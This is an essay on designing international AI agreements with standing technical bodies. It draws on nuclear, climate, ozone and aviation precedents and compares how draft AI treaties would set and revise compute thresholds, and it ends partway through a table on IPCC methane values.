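# Designing international AI agreements with standing technical bodies: precedents from nuclear, climate and aviation regimes

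## Why treaties leave technical numbers to expert bodies

Treaties that regulate a technology or a pollutant usually set out general duties, such as a duty to cut emissions, and then add the numbers, lists and definitions, called technical parameters, that specify what those duties require in practice. Many treaties put these parameters in an annex, a section for technical detail that governments can often change more easily than the main text. To keep the parameters current, governments have created technical bodies, which are permanent groups of experts or expert staff set up under an international agreement to advise on technical matters or settle them. Decisions with legal force mostly stay with a political body in which governments vote, such as a council, a board or a conference of the parties (the regular meeting of all member states). Nuclear, climate, ozone, aviation and chemical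 weapons agreements have worked this way for decades. Drafters of AI treaties now face the same design problem because their drafts rely on a limit on the computation used to train a model.

Precise treaty limits are easier to check than vague ones, but they go out of date sooner. An inspector can't check a factory against a duty to be careful, so the treaty needs a specific limit, such as a number of tonnes a year. But that number reflects what people knew and could build when they set it, and changing it ordinarily means going back to every government.

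### How states amend a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how states make, change and leave treaties, sets default rules for amendment, which negotiators can replace with their own. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. If the treaty has many parties, Article 40 gives each of them the right to be told of a proposed amendment and to help negotiate it. Under Article 40(4), the most important of these rules, an amendment binds an existing party only if that party joins it. Joining normally means ratification, a formal act of acceptance that in many countries needs a vote in parliament. A state that enters the treaty later is bound by the amended text, but the old text governs its dealings with any party that did not join the amendment. Article 41 allows a few parties to change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not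 forbid it and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact.

These defaults protect consent, but they slow amendments down. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted an amendment to stop exports of this waste from the mostly rich members of the OECD to other countries. The amendment was still not in force in August 2006 (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*), and it took effect only in 2019.

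The default rules can also leave parties bound by different versions of the same treaty. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants first listed 12 substances, and its parties later added more. At the time of *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of 691 environmental agreements, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China eleven. The survey also gives the example of a treaty with six parties, which form 15 pairs of states with duties to each other. If one party refuses an amendment, the old text still governs 5 of the 15 pairs. If two refuse, it governs 9, more than half.

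### Ways around repeated ratification

One option is to postpone the numbers. A framework convention sets objectives, broad duties and a standing conference of the parties, and leaves specific obligations to later treaties, called protocols, which states ratify separately. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on whether AI needs such a convention, point out that the wait for these later treaties can vary widely. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the UN climate convention, while the Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention on the ozone layer by four months. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI, with firm duties from the start wherever states already agree. A framework convention is easier to sign at the outset, but each protocol still needs ratification, so on its own it does little to help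 with numbers that soon go out of date.

Some treaties have annexes with an opt-out rule, which lawyers also call tacit acceptance. Under this rule, a change binds a state unless it objects, or declares a difference, by a deadline. Gehring gives 90 days as a common period. A government that does nothing therefore takes on the new duty, whereas under ordinary amendment it would stay free of it. Drafters have added various safeguards. A change to an annex of the 1992 Baltic Sea convention fails if a single party objects, and under the 1979 convention on European wildlife it fails if a third of the parties object. Under the 1946 whaling convention, one state's objection gives the others more time to object, so that no country is bound by a limit that its competitor has just escaped.

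Voting rules govern the earlier step, adoption. Many political bodies adopt decisions by consensus, meaning that no participating state formally objects, so a single state can block a decision. A majority rule removes that power. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, calls conferences of the parties "international legislatures", and some of them can outvote a member. Majority rule goes furthest when members cannot opt out of the result. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, describes how certain amendments at the International Monetary Fund bind every member, including those that voted against them, once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve. The United States holds more than 15 per cent of the votes, so these amendments cannot pass without its approval.

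Of the 491 amendment procedures in *Treaty amendment procedures*, about 54 per cent give every state a veto over adoption. Only 30 deny a dissenting state both a veto and an opt-out. In 16 of those, the change binds the dissenter unless it leaves the treaty, and the other 14 expel a state that will not accept the change. Procedures for annexes are less strict, and just over half combine a majority vote with the right of the minority to opt out. Environmental treaties with their own amendment procedure have had 1.42 amendments on average, against 0.10 for those without. That gap probably overstates the procedure's effect, since negotiators are more likely to include a procedure when they expect to revise the treaty.

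### What goes into a technical parameter

A number in a treaty annex usually reflects both the facts and decisions about how much risk is acceptable and who bears the cost, even though it looks like a finding.

The first sulphur protocol to the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution in Europe and North America committed its parties to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993. A joint monitoring programme measured how much sulphur each country emitted and where it came down, but no measurement could show that the cut should be 30 per cent rather than 20 or 50. That choice depended on how much damage to lakes and forests governments would accept. Choosing a flat percentage was also a decision about cost, because it required the same proportional cut from a country whose sulphur fell on its neighbours as from one whose sulphur blew out to sea. Governments later used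 the programme's figures to set different targets for different countries, which changed who paid as much as it improved accuracy. The protocol did not cover the years after 1993, so the parties' executive body had to record a "common understanding" that emissions should not rise again.

Experts have a special claim to answer only the first question. Gehring finds that successful treaty systems separate expert assessment from the bargaining that follows it, so experts prepare decisions but do not make them. A matter can be called technical and still require political bargaining. The endangered species convention's species lists and the whaling convention's catch limits can both be amended by simplified procedures, yet governments have fought bitterly over elephants and whales. Gehring suggests that this experience made negotiators wary, and that later environmental treaties, except the Montreal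 Protocol, mostly reserved fast procedures for details that few people care about. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be seeking a fast procedure for its most important number.

### A scale of authority

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, speak of international delegation whenever at least two states empower an international body to decide something or to act. The decisions need not be binding, so a panel that only writes reports counts. They distinguish eight types of authority, among them research and advice, agenda-setting, and regulation, which includes changing annexes. For technical parameters a simpler scale is enough, running from the weakest power to the strongest:

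1. **Assess.** The technical body reports what is known and leaves the response to governments.
2. **Recommend.** It proposes a particular value or measure, which governments may ignore.
3. **Draft rules that governments adopt.** It writes the text on which the political body decides.
4. **Set working values.** It fixes figures that inspectors or regulators then use, within bounds that governments laid down beforehand.
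5. **Act at once in an emergency.** It imposes a measure first, and the political body reviews it afterwards.

The following sections first cover what the drafters of AI treaties want from this scale, then go through its steps roughly in order. Many bodies are on several steps at once, and a body's formal step doesn't measure its influence very well. A government can vote down a recommendation, but Gehring observes that once a shared assessment has found substitutes for a harmful chemical, a government can no longer oppose a ban by saying that none exist. It has to either admit that it is protecting an industry or accept the ban.

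### The case for delegation and the case against

*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) uses a large data set drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series and finds that almost half of all international agreements delegate some function. States most often delegate dispute settlement, which is quite different from letting experts revise a limit. They are more likely to delegate to outside bodies when they face uncertainty or enforcement problems, and when the parties are numerous and unlike one another. A broad AI treaty would meet all of these conditions.

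Bradley and Kelley describe what states get in return for delegating. A standing body builds expertise by doing the same task repeatedly and by pooling what many governments know. It saves time because governments need not reopen negotiations over each detail. It can also make promises more believable, since a government may sincerely accept a strict limit today but want a looser one once the limit constrains its own industry. Bradley and Kelley make this last point chiefly about bodies that monitor and enforce, but it also applies to bodies that set technical numbers. Gehring adds that each government has less chance to bargain for its own exception if governments agree on general criteria before they know which cases will come up, and let someone else decide those cases.

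The main objection is that states may be bound without their consent. Helfer argues that consent makes compliance more likely in a legal system with no police, because it puts a government's reputation behind the rule and gives the national legislature a say. Relying on consent produces what he calls a participation deficit, since states whose cooperation the treaty needs can stay out. Binding them without their consent formally closes that gap, but it may widen the compliance deficit, because a state can ignore a rule it never wanted.

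Helfer thinks the usual reply, that a state agreed to the procedure when it joined, misses the point. A government can still refuse to comply, and is more tempted to do so the more burdensome the new rule is. Gehring, citing the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée, accepts that a state's silence under opt-out rules may be read as implicit consent, but suspects that this reading mostly serves to rescue the doctrine of consent. Scott, however, holds in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the innovations in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from consent. Judging by the survey's figures, Scott seems right about most treaties. Helfer's worry applies to the rare ones that allow no opt-out, and even there he does not think the trade-off is inevitable, because states may follow a rule they never accepted if each gains by complying as long as the others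 do.

The other objection is to the experts themselves. Hathaway (2008) describes critics, the "New Sovereigntists", who complain that delegation takes authority away from domestic lawmakers. In Bradley and Kelley's terms, the staff of an international body may want different things from the states that created it, and the more independent the body, the harder it is to correct. States cannot fully avoid this problem, because a body that governments can easily correct is also one they can pressure, and it loses credibility when they do.

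Bradley and Kelley also find that delegation burdens states most in matters of security, and burdens some far more than others. Inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places the same formal restrictions on Iran and the Dominican Republic, but only Iran has had much to give up. A limit on AI training would likewise fall mostly on the few countries able to train the largest models. Powerful states have also tended to guard their veto. In the environmental survey, treaties that include the United States or Russia lean towards procedures that require every party's consent. Treaties that include China lean towards majority voting with an opt-out, partly because China joins mainly large global treaties.

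### FLOP and compute thresholds

Proposals for AI bodies have left much of this open. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 of these proposals and listed voting rules and the rules for updating a body's mandate among the unsettled questions.

The technical number at issue is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule or a ban applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training a standard language model takes roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text), so a model with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters and 10<sup>13</sup> tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training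 begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and as researchers find more efficient training methods, the same ability takes less of it. If the requirement halves every *h* years, a capability that took *C* FLOP when a treaty was signed takes *C* × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> after *t* years. If *h* were one year, a value chosen purely for illustration, the threshold would have to fall eightfold in three years to keep covering the same capability. The Kyoto Protocol took about seven years to go from adoption to entry into force, and over seven years the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 128.

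## What draft AI treaties would let a technical body decide

Since 2023, researchers have published several draft AI treaties built around a compute threshold, and all of them had to consider who could change the threshold later. None of the drafts comes from talks between governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest, with fifteen articles and notes on the reasons and precedents for each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI far beyond human ability. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely.

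Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, which they put in the articles to make the draft concrete. They think a real treaty might well leave such details out of its main text, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections for the IAEA to work out with each country.

### Four linked limits

The November 2025 draft has four main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the Strict Threshold).
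- Nobody may put more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP into post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.
- Governments must report every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) before it starts, and inspectors must approve it.
- Owners must keep any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility that is open to inspection. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

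The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed need 7.3 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could exceed the lower training limit in about a week, but reaching the upper limit, the Strict Threshold, would be impractical. If the Strict Threshold fell to 10<sup>23</sup>, the same cluster would reach it in 73 days, and the permitted cluster size would probably have to fall as well. A body that can change one of these limits therefore needs the power to change the others.

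The Strict Threshold is low even by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. Many of these models are free to download, so no treaty could recall them. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from improving them much further. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model.

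The low limit also leaves some room for algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could do with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP what took 10<sup>24</sup> at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, so that their limits stay useful for longer.

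### What the Coalition Technical Body would do

The draft has two organs, an Executive Council of governments and a Coalition Technical Body that does the expert work under a Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and may reappoint them once. It can recall the Director-General only by consensus, so a single dissatisfied government could not force a dismissal, though it could prevent a second term.

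Under Article XIII, the technical body's officials may test any model that a developer has trained within the limits, to learn how capable a model trained with a given amount of computation can now be. If models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP start to do what only much larger ones could do before, the officials have evidence that a threshold is now too high. They would also watch for new ways of prompting, since these can greatly improve an old model's performance. Governments may receive a summary of the results, but they get no access to models trained elsewhere unless the owner agrees. The Director-General may publish details if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

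The technical body also keeps the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of permitted techniques such as network designs, training algorithms and ways of generating training data. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only listed techniques, and inspectors check the code against the list before training begins. The whitelist prevents developers from using a clever new method at scale until the technical body has added it, which a compute limit alone would not do. For a developer working within the compute limits, the whitelist might matter more than the limits.

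Other powers go further. The technical body can:

- order a pause to one training run, or to a whole class of runs, if monitoring turns up worrying behaviour;
- choose the methods for verifying how chips are used, and require owners to switch chips off where no method gives enough assurance;
- sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban;
- grant exemptions for uses such as safety testing, medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the Director-General deems them safe.

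An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the facility and approve in writing any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Either can refuse, so the technical body does not make the final decision on individual runs.

### How a limit changes

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. An ordinary change to a threshold goes through these steps:

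1. The technical body, through its Director-General, proposes a new value.
2. The Council members consider it. Any decision that the Council itself takes needs consensus, and each member can veto a decision of the technical body.
3. If a member objects, the old value stays.

The wording leaves some doubt about the second step. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that they take effect only if both governments agree. In Article XIV it "may change" definitions and methods subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless someone objects. An opponent can block a change under either reading, but the difference matters when a government is slow, distracted or divided. If it doesn't respond, the change fails under the first reading and takes effect under the second. The second reading would also require a deadline for vetoes, and the draft has none.

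In urgent cases, where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research, with immediate effect. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member can refuse.

Suppose tests reveal a method that gives a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP abilities that everyone had thought required at least 10<sup>24</sup>. The Director-General lowers the Strict Threshold to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and developers everywhere must stop larger runs that day. If either China or the United States does not approve the new limit a month later, it goes back to 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could then reissue the change, which would turn a thirty-day power into a permanent one. It is also unclear whether the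 change would last the full thirty days, since each Council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring every Council member to agree lets the agreement resist short-term pressure to relax its limits. Consensus does prevent either country from raising the threshold alone, but it also lets either country block a reduction. Because a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve, a government that wants a looser limit can refuse each reduction instead of proposing an increase.

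The approval of individual runs partly fixes this weakness. If the United States blocked the lower limit in the example, Chinese inspectors could still refuse every declared run above 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, including American ones. One member can thus impose a stricter limit in practice, without a vote, for as long as it likes. Approval doesn't help with training below the Monitored Threshold or on clusters too small to register, because nobody has to ask for it there. If the Director-General cut the Monitored Threshold to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and a member let the cut lapse, inspectors could not refuse runs between the new threshold and the old one. A single veto therefore does most harm when it blocks a change to the Monitored Threshold or to the cluster size that requires registration. After a few years of algorithmic progress, these may also be the numbers that most need to change.

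States outside the Council have no vote, though they may recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join Council debates if invited. An amendment to the main text takes effect for everyone once the Council members agree. Very few environmental treaties deny a dissenting party both a veto and an opt-out, and MIRI's draft would deny both to all but two parties. Leaving is hardly an alternative, since a state must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it left, other states could act against it if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, with military force as a last resort.

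Scher and colleagues answer that the two countries would dominate any AI agreement, and that having fewer decision-makers makes the agreement easier to adapt. They expect other states to join because only parties would be allowed to own AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. This may persuade states to join, but it does little to address Helfer's point that governments are tempted to ignore burdensome rules they never accepted.

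### The version with a majority vote

A quite different version of MIRI's draft, from September 2025, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Article III* of that version sets up an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation, with a conference of all the parties, a Council and a Technical Secretariat. The limits on training and the thirty-day emergency power are the same as in the November draft, but the rules for using them differ, as *Article IV* on training and *Article XIV* on revision also show.

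| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Ordinary change to a limit | Majority of the Council | Any member can block |
| Emergency change after 30 days | 24 hours to seek consensus, then a majority vote | Every member must approve |
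| Exemptions for safe uses | Two-thirds of the Council | The technical body, unless a member vetoes |
| Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 30 days' silence from the agency means approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Amendment of the main text | Any party can block | The Council by consensus |

Under the September rules, no single government could end an emergency tightening of a limit. If all fifteen members voted, eight could keep the new limit in force. Ten members make a quorum, and if only ten voted, six would be enough. The permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together on a limit that would mainly affect American and Chinese companies.

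A majority can also raise a limit, so eight states that wanted more capable AI could outvote seven cautious ones. This draft therefore lacks the protection against relaxation that Scher and colleagues claim for the November text. Half of the ten elected seats are up for election every year, so a majority that adopted a strict limit one year might not exist the next.

The main text is harder to change in the September version. A third of the parties must support an amendment before it can be formally considered, and all must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A single rejection blocks the change for every party, as with annexes to the Baltic Sea convention, whereas an opt-out rule would exempt only the party that objected.

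By cutting the membership from fifteen to two, the drafters removed the risk that a majority overrides a great power but created the risk that one great power blocks everyone. The change is probably more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but it is worse suited to the emergency power's purpose of responding to a sudden discovery and keeping the response in place. Scher and colleagues mention a possible compromise but did not include it in their text. It would use wording like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a less strict procedure for technical changes than for amendments. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 has the same numbers and voting rules as the November draft.

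### Handing the threshold to an agency or to national institutes

An older proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would formally give experts more power. It too would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and it would have governments regulate developers from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP upwards. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as methods improve. The parties would also commit to negotiating in good faith over a new international agency. That agency would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

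Miotti and Wasil include no government veto over the agency and no voting rule for the yearly review. Their agency would have more authority over its central number than MIRI's technical body has, but it would exist only if the parties later agreed to create it. Until then, governments would make decisions at the Geneva meetings, probably by consensus, as they are used to doing, which would again let any one of them block a decision.

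The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would let developers train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits. Existing national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could add other measures if compute proved too crude. If they judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that its development stopped.

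This division of labour is clear as long as the institutes agree. Scholefield and colleagues do not say what happens if the American institute finds a model acceptable and another country's institute does not, or if two institutes want different thresholds. They consider China's membership essential, but when they wrote, they could find no official national institute there, only five organisations that together did similar work.

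The institutes are also part of their governments. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), researchers asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements about such thresholds. The experts generally thought that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds, and that neither AI companies nor governments should do so alone. Neither a network of government institutes nor a Council made up of two governments would meet that condition.

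Scholefield and colleagues also compared thresholds across earlier proposals for international agreements and found figures from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The figures differ partly because some thresholds trigger oversight and others a ban. Even so, such a wide range suggests that the first threshold in any treaty would be a rough judgement that needs early correction. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions might be needed as often as every couple of months. A yearly conference could not make changes that often, and a council that needs consensus might not be able to either.

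### Who decides when the limits may rise

The drafts so far have concentrated on imposing and lowering limits. Scher and colleagues list what might justify lifting theirs, including an AI safety field with years of success and a consensus that its methods work, but they leave the details open. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, takes up the question of when to lift limits. Finke examined the exit terms of earlier arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly dealt with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

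Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a test that, once met, allows the compute limit to rise. A good condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen. It should also be easy to verify, leave governments enough control and have some precedent. These aims conflict. Progress in safety research is relevant to risk but hard to measure, while an expiry date is perfectly verifiable but unrelated to risk. Finke ranks accuracy first and national control second. Companies that stand to profit will work to meet the literal terms of any test, and opponents of AI may try to keep it from being met. For example, if the test were a period without AI accidents, someone could cause one on purpose.

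Finke sees two reasons why governments would object to leaving the decision to a council of experts. They may weigh the dangers differently from the experts, perhaps caring more about mass unemployment and less about AI that escapes control. They may also be more or less cautious than the experts about the same danger. States that expected to lose control of these decisions would be less willing to sign.

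Finke would therefore limit training from the first day and have the parties set up a new organisation, which would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to deal with AI out of human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke would also consider letting a chosen group of signatories accept the conditions if unanimity looked too unlikely.

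The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research first and agreed on controls later. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster. Controls would apply at once, and the terms for relaxing them would be set later. Watching the controls operate for a few years should also help the organisation write better terms.

MIRI's draft has no end date, and its limits stay in place if the Council cannot agree. Finke's agreement, by contrast, is due to end after five years, with no further fallback if the parties fail to agree on an extension, so the limits would presumably lapse. A government that wanted to end them could reject every proposed condition until the agreement expired. Finke sees a related problem with expiry dates in general, since developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to race ahead.

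Finke also proposes a withdrawal notice period of four months, much shorter than MIRI's twelve. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to rival the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a four-month notice period could respond before the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

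### Objections and replies

A common criticism of such limits is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They acknowledge that their approach depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large amounts of computation, and they saw early signs that this was changing in models that improve by computing longer over each answer. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit anyway, because data and algorithms get better. Both points make the power to revise the limit more important, but they also suggest that revising it will not always be enough, which is why Scher and colleagues add the whitelist and the restrictions on research.

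Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as others would prefer, because there may be no clear warning and delay would make the technical body's job harder. Their draft mostly regulates training. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, inspectors would also have to control everyday use of AI, which is far more intrusive.

The draft's powers also worry people who fear authoritarian government, because officials would know where the chips are, read training code and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might let between one and ten people decide how to use it. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But they are comparing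 the agreement with having no agreement, which does not show that this one needs a Council of two, or that developers and smaller states should have so little recourse against the technical body's decisions.

MIRI says a common objection is that governments lack the political will. It answers that this is true of many policies until a crisis, a near miss or a shift in public opinion suddenly changes things. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development, and they sketched a gradual path that reaches the full agreement only at the fourth stage. At the second stage, the two countries would warn each other of training runs above agreed thresholds. The technical body would not exist yet, so the two governments would have to set the first thresholds and update them themselves.

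## How the IPCC advises governments without deciding for them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known body at the weakest step of the scale, where experts assess and governments decide. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded it in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Scientists write its reports, but the panel consists of government delegates, who commission the reports and formally endorse them. The IPCC does no research of its own, sets no emission limit and has no power over any country's policy. But the parties to the climate treaties write some of its numbers into binding rules through separate decisions.

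The UN originally asked the IPCC for an assessment, recommendations and elements that a future climate convention might contain, as Bommasani recounts in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which presents the IPCC as a model for AI researchers. Governments then negotiated that convention themselves, in 1992, and the IPCC took on a narrower role. Its rules now call for summaries that are "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". IPCC authors can estimate how far the world would warm under a given path of emissions and what a lower path would cost, but they do not recommend a path.

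*The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with IPCC participants, describes one such estimate, published in a box in the fourth assessment in 2007. The box divided the work of cutting emissions between developed and developing countries. Under its strictest climate target, developed countries would cut their emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The box shaped the climate talks in Bali that December, but governments eventually rejected its approach. Governments also influence what scientists study. Few scientists had studied a warming limit of 1.5°C before governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement in 2015 and invited the IPCC to report on it.

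### From outline to approved summary

A full assessment comes out every five to seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to reduce emissions. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) last amended at a session in Georgia, each group's report goes through these steps:

1. **Scoping.** Invited experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
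2. **Writing.** The working group's elected officers choose the authors, mostly from names that governments and observer organisations put forward. The authors assess published research and must describe competing views that have significant support. They express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent.
3. **Expert review.** Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and never less than six unless governments decide otherwise.
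4. **Government and expert review.** Both groups have at least eight weeks for the second draft. Each government sends a single set of comments.
5. **Last comments.** Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists will read.
6. **Approval.** Delegates meet and go through the summary line by line. They also accept the full report behind it.

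Governments in the IPCC can approve, adopt or accept a text. To approve it, they discuss and agree on every line. To adopt it, they go through it section by section. To accept it, they only agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, and the cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. Line-by-line work is slow, and for the synthesis report that closes each cycle, the rules set aside five to seven working days to approve a summary of five to ten pages and adopt a longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

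Delegates work by consensus. The 1991 rules required them to make every effort to agree and, if they failed, to explain the differing views and record them on request. In principle, a government that dislikes a sentence can register its dissent without stopping the others. But the officers who chair the session want a text that every government supports, and dropping the disputed sentence is often the quickest way to get one.

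### What authors can defend and governments can cut

The authors attend the approval session and judge whether each proposed change to the summary fits the underlying report. This should prevent delegates from inserting claims that have no basis in the chapters. It is harder for the authors to stop delegates from making the wording vaguer or deleting findings, because a summary can omit a well-supported finding without contradicting the report.

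Governments have less control over the chapters than over the summary. The lead authors are responsible for the chapters' content, and governments accept or reject them as a whole. After acceptance, the only substantive changes allowed are those needed to make the chapters consistent with the approved summary, and the authors must list these changes in writing. Governments can therefore influence the chapters to a limited extent through the summary.

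The best-documented dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve Working Group III's summary for the fifth assessment. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, told the Financial Times that governments deleted nearly 75 per cent of the summary's section on that subject (Clark, 2014, *IPCC SPM report was greatly watered down*). Stavins (2014) described a gruelling week of negotiation in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* In a passage that Carbon Brief quoted, he wrote that he was surprised how freely governments insisted on detailed changes for purely political reasons.

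The working group's co-chairs replied to Stavins's complaint in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), calling his questions relevant and important. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where one of them worked, confirmed in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) that material had been removed because governments could not agree on it.

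Stavins himself qualified the charge in a follow-up article in Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*. He wrote that governments had added nothing to his section and had deleted text only because they disagreed among themselves. They had not changed the full chapter, which has 79 pages of text. The full chapter is a safeguard for specialists, but it helps other readers less. Authors interviewed for *The Politics of Approval* expected hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter.

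Governments sometimes delete text for reasons other than obstruction. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third. For a government with few scientists on the author teams, the approval session is the best chance to challenge how others have framed the problem. At the Berlin session, delegates also argued over how to group countries, which matters a great deal when deciding which group should cut its emissions.

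### How an IPCC number becomes law

Climate targets usually cover several gases at once, so governments need a rate of exchange between them. They use the global warming potential (GWP), which compares the heat that one kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen period with the heat that one kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period:

GWP(*H*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*H*</sup> *F*<sub>gas</sub>(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*H*</sup> *F*<sub>CO₂</sub>(*t*) d*t*

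*H* is the period in years, and *F*(*t*) is the rate at which whatever remains of the kilogram traps heat *t* years after release. Multiplying tonnes of a gas by its GWP gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but most of it leaves the air within about two decades. Its GWP therefore depends heavily on the period. In the fifth assessment it is 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100. Scientists can calculate both values, but they can't settle which period a treaty should use, because that depends on how much weight governments give to warming in the near future. The parties chose 100 years and have kept to it, while the value for methane has changed several times:

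| IPCC report | Methane's GWP over 100 years | When the parties adopted it | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second assessment, 1995 | 21 | Kyoto, 1997 | Kyoto Protocol targets for 2008–2012 |
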